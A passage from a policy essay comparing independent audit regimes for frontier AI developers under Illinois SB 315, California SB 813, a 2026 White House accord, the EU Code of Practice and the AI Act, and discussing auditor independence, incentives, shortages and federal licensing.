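The lead auditor signs the report, which goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The state doesn't automatically receive the full report. If officials ask for access, the developer may still apply the redactions the Act permits, which cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and information that other laws protect.

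No provision requires the developer to give the state the unredacted audit report. One provision could suggest otherwise, because it exempts "any unredacted version" that the state possesses from freedom of information requests. But that exemption only keeps a full report confidential if the state happens to obtain one, for example because a developer volunteers it or a court orders it in a lawsuit.

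The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, so the state will at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. Illinois officials could still end up reading an assessor's conclusions without the evidence, as the British parliamentary committee did with Anthropic. The obvious remedy is to have the auditor send the full report to the attorney general on the day it goes to the developer. This would expose few additional secrets, because the Act already exempts the report from public disclosure.

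The Illinois Act gives the auditor no reporting channel of its own to the state. It protects a developer's safety staff if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but it doesn't clearly protect the auditor's staff, and it lets the developer bind the auditor to confidentiality. An auditor who resigns halfway through, even after reading everything, doesn't have to tell the authorities, whereas a representative under the EU AI Act must tell them when it resigns over a breach, though it may never have seen the model.

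### The price of a false pass in Illinois

A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the Act covers, which take in $500 million a year. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

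An honest report gives the auditor some leverage, because a published finding that the developer broke its framework provides the attorney general with most of what it needs for a case. The publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the fine. But the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor can't stop a release.

Auditors face no penalty under the Act, because its ban on misleading statements and its fines apply to developers. An auditor who knowingly signed a false report could still face a fraud claim under other law, and a licensed accountant could face professional discipline. The lead auditor's signature also puts that person's reputation at stake. These are reasons to be careful, but they existed before the Act, and an investor or customer would first have to discover that the report was false.

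An auditor who reports violations may lose the client, because the developer still chooses its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reforms. The Act usefully prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results. But it doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client. It also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer advice or assessing controls that it helped design, although the report would have to disclose the conflict.

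Legislators could have loosened this tie by building on a charge already in the Act. From 2027, each large developer must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency and pay its share of what the agency spends on administering the Act. The agency could collect auditors' fees through the same charge and assign the auditors itself. That would require an amendment and enough expertise at the agency to choose auditors well.

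### California designates auditors that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, concerns auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates because they have shown they can assess AI risks and identify the right methods for doing so. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate IVOs by 1 January 2028. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop procedures and criteria, and must report their findings to the Legislature. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

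The first version proposed a different system, in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year periods. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met the bodies' requirements. In return, if someone injured by a certified system sued its developer, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

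The injured person could have rebutted this presumption, for instance with internal messages showing that the developer had ignored a warning. But somebody harmed by a model usually has no such messages at first and may struggle to get them. In the meantime, the certificate would have counted as evidence of care. The presumption would have written into law the deference to compliance structures that Lauren Edelman observed in American courts.

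The presumption would also have given developers a reason to prefer lenient certifiers, who would have been easier to satisfy than strict ones and provided the same legal protection. To counter this, the draft would have had the attorney general write conflict-of-interest rules, but it would have relied heavily on them.

The digest of the enacted version contains no presumption. A developer can still show a court a favourable assessment, which the court can weigh with the other evidence. But developers now have much less reason to hire an IVO, because the law doesn't require it and the promised presumption is gone. Demand will have to come from customers, insurers and the audits that Illinois makes compulsory. Illinois doesn't require auditors to have a California designation, but a developer may well choose one that does for credibility.

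In between, legislators considered a new state commission on AI safety and linked SB 813 to another bill, AB 1405, so that SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also did. The state would have developed procedures to suspend or terminate an AI auditor's registration. The final version of SB 813 dropped both the commission and the link. Registration is worth keeping because it gives the state something to take away from a bad auditor. Designation as an IVO can serve the same purpose if the agency's rules let it withdraw the designation and it is prepared to do so. Otherwise, the designation would mostly help IVOs market themselves.

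California's IVOs also report to the Legislature every year, unlike Illinois auditors, and can expect questions from legislators. This comes closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than publishing a redacted document on a developer's website, but its value depends on what an IVO may tell legislators about its clients.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the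 board receives everyone's reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also said it is very hard to have somebody come in and examine such complex models, which is the auditor's job.

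The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the last step, under which companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance.

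A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with any auditor, and, as Stan points out, the rules set no date by which the auditors must finish. The order of the deadlines also means that a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor will presumably use, and before the board committee has met to review anything, so management will probably choose the auditor and agree the scope. Requiring an independent committee of the board to hire the auditor would cost the companies nothing. American listed companies already have to do this for their financial auditors, because managers shouldn't pick the people who check their accounts.

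Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, issues a favourable report and turns out to have helped design the controls it was judging. Customers might then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. These gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements.

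Under the accord, auditors report to the company's board. Directors can order changes that an outside auditor can't, and an auditor reporting to them doesn't have to persuade the managers whose work it criticises. But the accord doesn't guarantee the public or the government a copy of the auditor's report. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed and the directors accepted the risk, people outside the company might not find out.

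Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the commitments were a start and that the companies would do more, Duball reports. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Both could be right. The accord leaves room for its measures to become law later, and auditors will start work under it a year before they do under the Illinois rules. A developer satisfied with the auditor it hires in December 2026 can keep it for the Illinois audit in 2028, so a hurried choice this month could last for years.

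### Outside tests under the EU's code

AI providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. These evaluators examine the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditor examines whether the company kept its promises.

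One of the two exceptions lets a provider skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the process. This avoids a full evaluation of each small update. But the provider makes the comparison, and New York's employers have shown how readily companies conclude that a rule doesn't apply to them.

The other exception is for a provider that looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The provider must then take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators could decline because the provider offered them too little time or access, so the AI Office should ask them why they declined.

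A provider that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

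An expert appointed this way avoids most of the problems with auditors that developers hire. The provider can't choose the expert, decline to renew the contract or edit the findings, which go directly to an authority that can restrict the model. But these evaluations may be infrequent. Annual audits examine companies that have given no cause for suspicion, while an evaluation under Article 92 is more likely to happen after something has gone wrong. Evaluations also take staff and money, which regulators usually lack. And an expert who has spent years testing frontier models has probably worked with at least one of the companies that make them.

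### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Opponents of compulsory audits can object on practical grounds that nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer and that hardly anyone is able to do it.

The Illinois Act illustrates the first by requiring auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, and some of them apply to any compliance audit. But they don't help an auditor decide whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough for dangerous abilities, so competent auditors could disagree. Developers would then pay for reports that mean little, and the public might trust those reports too much.

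California's agency has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins, to finish its work on standards. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to plan their audits without it.

One reply is that existing methods can mostly handle the Illinois audit. Auditors routinely check whether a company followed its written procedures, and the Act requires the audit firm to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Another reply is that standards tend to follow demand. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI assurance company AIUC have begun offering a SOC 2 examination together with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. This service is aimed at AI agents in business use, so it doesn't settle how to audit a developer's handling of catastrophic risk, but it does suggest that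 there is demand for AI audits.

The shortage of auditors is a harder problem. Outside evaluators are already struggling with the pace of development, and six companies are now looking for an auditor in the same month. The EU's Code excuses a provider that has searched and found no one, but the Illinois Act has no such exception. A developer that can't find a competent auditor in 2028 would have to break the law or lower its standards, and the latter would be easier.

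Scarcity can also both strengthen and weaken an auditor's independence. A developer can't easily replace one of the few firms that understand its work, so that firm can hold its position when the developer objects. But a specialist with only half a dozen possible clients loses a large part of its market when one of them leaves. Large accounting firms depend less on any single developer's audit fee, but they are also the most likely to want other business from that developer.

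The two objections are better reasons to delay or narrow the audits than to abandon them, since auditors learn to examine developers mainly through practice. A reasonable first round would cover only claims that a second assessor could check, such as whether the developer ran its promised tests and monitored its internal agents. The auditors would state clearly that they give no opinion on whether the models are safe. Illinois requires something close to this. The risk is that headlines about "audits of AI models" will lead readers to think the audits cover more than they do.

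### An auditor of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that would expose auditors to consequences, which the Illinois Act does not do. It could bar a firm whose evidence didn't support its conclusion, without waiting for a catastrophe or proving that the auditor had lied.

The small size of the field would help. If ten developers come under the Illinois Act, the overseer could inspect all ten audits every year, while the PCAOB can inspect only a sample. It could also repeat a few of the tests to check the results, as the colleges did in Gujarat. The Illinois Act already keeps an auditor's working papers confidential if they reach the state. The Act would also have to give the overseer a right to demand those papers and forbid developers from preventing auditors from keeping any.

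The overseer would be difficult to staff because it needs people who could do the audits themselves, and there are already too few of them. At least at first, each inspector it hires may mean one fewer auditor. It would also be reluctant to bar one of three capable firms, and the firms would know it. Lesser penalties would be more credible, such as a fine, a published reprimand or a rule that the firm can't audit the same developer the following year.

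The changes at the PCAOB in 2025 and 2026 suggest that an overseer's independence isn't guaranteed either. A levy on all large developers, like the one Illinois uses to fund its agency, would protect the overseer from budget cuts better than annual funding from legislators.

A state could start without waiting for Congress. The same few firms would probably audit the same few developers everywhere, so an auditor that lost its standing in California would struggle to keep its clients in Illinois.

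### Federal licensing

Audits would have much more force if developers needed a licence. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get one from an independent federal body. To qualify, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants itself.

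Under such a licensing system, an unfavourable audit could keep a model off the market, so a $1 million fine would no longer be the worst outcome for the developer. The developer would have a strong reason to fix what the auditor found, but an equally strong reason to pressure the auditor, because a delay of a few months could cost it far more than any audit fee. Licensing therefore makes it more important for the authority to choose and pay the auditor, or to audit the model with its own staff as the senators suggested.

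Licensing has drawbacks that auditing alone doesn't. A company that already has a licence benefits when its rivals have to wait for theirs, and large developers can afford the lawyers. The licensing body would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which auditors of online platforms declined to do and Illinois leaves to developers. If the body can't decide this well, it may only check that the application is complete. A licence granted on that basis would be more misleading than any other certificate, because the government would have issued it.

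Federal legislation has poor prospects for now. Duball reports that Trump opposes it and Congress is at an impasse. The Illinois Act already lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Act if the state finds the two substantially equivalent, including on incident reports and independent audits. The accord doesn't appear to qualify, since its four layers include no duty to report incidents. A federal licence without an independent audit wouldn't qualify either, although Congress could override the state law altogether.

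### The instruments compared

The table applies the five conditions to the auditor or evaluator under each instrument, as the rules stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Access | Competence | Leverage over the developer | Independence | Exposure of the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Legal right to necessary materials; unclear on running models and interviews | "Demonstrated competence", which no authority checks in advance | Published findings, fines of up to $1 million and then $3 million | No financial interests or payment by result, but the developer chooses and pays | None under the Act; only general law and reputation |
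| California SB 813, rules due by 2028 | No developer has to hire an IVO | The state designates IVOs for their expertise | Weak, since developers can go without | Depends on the agency's criteria | Annual report to the state; loss of the title if the agency's rules allow it |
| White House accord | Not defined | Not defined | The board committee should have problems fixed | The accord calls for it without defining it | None in the accord |
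| EU Code of Practice | Enough for the evaluator to test the model | The provider must find qualified evaluators | The AI Office can act on poor results | Evaluators must be independent, but the provider appoints them | None in the Code |
| AI Office evaluation under the AI Act | Legal right to the model, including source code | Depends on the Office's staff and experts | The Commission can fine the provider or restrict the model | The Commission chooses the experts | Courts can review the Commission's decisions; experts risk little beyond future appointments |
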